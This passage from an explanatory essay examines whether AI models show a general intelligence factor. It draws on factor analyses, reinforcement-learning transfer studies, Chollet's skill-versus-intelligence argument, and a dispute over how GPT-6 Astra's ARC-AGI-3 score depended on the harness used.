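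Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical regularity and a general factor as a cause, such as mental speed or a particular brain network. The studies of language models establish the regularity, but they give no reason to think that it has the same cause in models and people, or any single cause, so they reveal little about cognitive architecture. Han and colleagues found that large models use partly separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning, but scores on these abilities could still rise together.

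Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. A gain on one task suggests gains on others in the deep world, but in the contingent world it mostly shows what the developer has been spending money on.

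Epoch AI cites the second component in its data, which it calls "Claudiness", as slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have strengthened the pattern.

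The weakness in mathematics has not lasted either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives Claude Fable 5 87.8 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, ahead of 83.0 per cent for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores don't show whether Anthropic put more work into mathematics or the improvement came along with others.

Krakauer thinks models have been growing more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length in late 2024. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among the newest. The newest group had four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change.

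He also argues that the general factor hides specialised abilities. When he subtracted it from the scores on five tests, 7 of the 10 correlations became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the factor, so subtracting it leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

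Competition mathematics stayed linked to graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school mathematics problems stayed linked to writing short programs (0.53). A gain in competition mathematics may therefore be a better sign of progress in difficult science than in routine programming.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Experiments can give better evidence about causes, because the researcher decides what the model is trained on. Most of the recent experiments use *reinforcement learning*, the reward-based training that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model.

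Studies of this question usually train models on mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained this way kept getting better at new mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. They improved only marginally at programming and science, and the larger models got worse at a type of logic puzzle. Results were better in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), where two small models trained on mathematics held steady or improved slightly on tests of general reasoning and programming. But if there were a strong general factor, we would expect a large gain in mathematics to come with much more than a slight improvement elsewhere.

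How far a gain spreads seems to depend on what the subjects have in common. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found some transfer between mathematics and programming, which both have strict rules, but little transfer from them to less structured subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six subjects and found that mathematics, programming and science all benefited from training on other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when models were trained on those same subjects.

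According to the paper, the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any subject helped bring out that knowledge. If this is right, the transfer is real but would extend only to subjects the model has partly learned, whereas general intelligence requires doing well at unfamiliar ones. Practice in other subjects also improved results much less on the harder mathematics and programming tests than on the easier ones.

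*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports much stronger transfer. In this experiment, the researchers trained a model on command-line sessions alone to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions.

| What the environment was for | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line (the only one in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
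| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

They conclude that the model learned how environments behave in general, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. That may explain part of the improvement, but the gains appeared within the first ten steps of training, and this model had never been trained to predict environments before. Some of the improvement could come from learning what the task was, since the task is the same in all four rows.

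Training on games has also improved models' performance on other tasks, which is relevant to any argument from Go. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained models that handle both pictures and text on simple visual games, and reports that they got better at other reasoning tests without losing general visual ability. Training on two games helped more than training on either alone. *STRATAGEM* (2026) notes that ordinary self-play rewards a model only for winning, so it doesn't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in only one game. The paper added a reward for reasoning that looked abstract, and reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

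These models could also read, write and do some mathematics before they played any games. AlphaGo could do none of this, so its skill at Go had no other abilities to improve. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer as "actively debated".

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

A model might do well on every available test because its developers prepared it for all of them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a model can gain skill from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

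Two people can reach the same chess rating, one after ten years of daily practice and the other after six months. They are equally skilled, but the second learns faster and is more likely to do well at an unfamiliar game. Their ratings alone would not distinguish them. Similarly, AlphaGo's victory established its skill at Go, but estimating its intelligence in Chollet's sense would also require counting the millions of games it trained on.

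The argument shows that a high score doesn't prove intelligence, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring system lacks intelligence. It also makes intelligence hard to measure, because someone has to decide how much a system already knew. For a model trained on much of the web, almost any task might resemble something in its training data.

Chollet responded with a test called ARC, now the first in a series run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and the rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player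 must explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The scores in OpenAI's announcement, along with Astra's comparable figure for the third test, can be used to check how far skill at one of these tests carries over to another.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 |

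GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect scores on the first two tests evidently did not guarantee even moderate success on the games, which present a different kind of novelty. Anyone who took those scores as proof that it could learn unfamiliar things would have expected it to do far better. This supports Chollet's distinction, and the evidence comes from his own puzzles, which he designed to be hard to prepare for. The models all scored so close to the maximum on the first two tests that their order there means little.

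### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published at the same time, gives both that figure and the 62.7 per cent in the table. The same model got both scores, but with a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one move to the next.

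ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. With them, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at its lowest reasoning effort setting, well above its best result on the standard harness.

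TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which many people compared, come from different harnesses. The article acknowledges that TNW, a technology news site, had made the comparison too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large jump between two models from one company.

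TNW's title goes too far, though. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning and doesn't tell it anything about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter may be the fairer condition for comparing the model with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because they all face the same restriction. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too, and Astra has not yet done that.

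Chollet's definition is about efficiency, which ARC Prize measured by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it reports that this expectation was wrong for Astra. However, the measure counts only experience within the game and leaves out all earlier training, through which Chollet would expect a developer to have given the model its skill.

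Astra kept track of the games by writing itself notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, with symbols for objects, controls and planned moves. The human players had no scratch pad. Whatever happened inside Astra, a system evidently doesn't have to work the way people do to learn an unfamiliar game efficiently.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When the foundation launched them, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

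There is still a good case for treating the jump as evidence of generality. The scores come from games that ARC Prize has not published, and playing them well requires exploring, guessing at goals and planning, which are useful in many other unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI had suggested using an unusual test that models had not seen in training to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test, although outsiders can't check what OpenAI trained Astra on, including whether it practised on similar games.

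If Astra had improved in general, it should also have improved at other tasks. OpenAI's announcement gives both models' scores on dozens of tests, including these.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 22.4 | 64.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3 | 57.9 |
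| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7 | 74.1 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Some of the gains are very large and span quite different fields, which is hard to explain if Astra had only learned to play small games. Others are negligible, and a widely used index of overall ability barely changed. Someone who knew only about the jump on ARC-AGI-3 would have been right to expect improvement elsewhere, but could not have predicted in which fields.

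These scores also don't show that one improvement caused the rest. OpenAI changed Astra's initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment training together, and says it added "targeted training for professional environments". That targeted training may have contributed more to the gain on professional tasks than whatever helped with the games. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one of the changes, and test them all on the same tasks.
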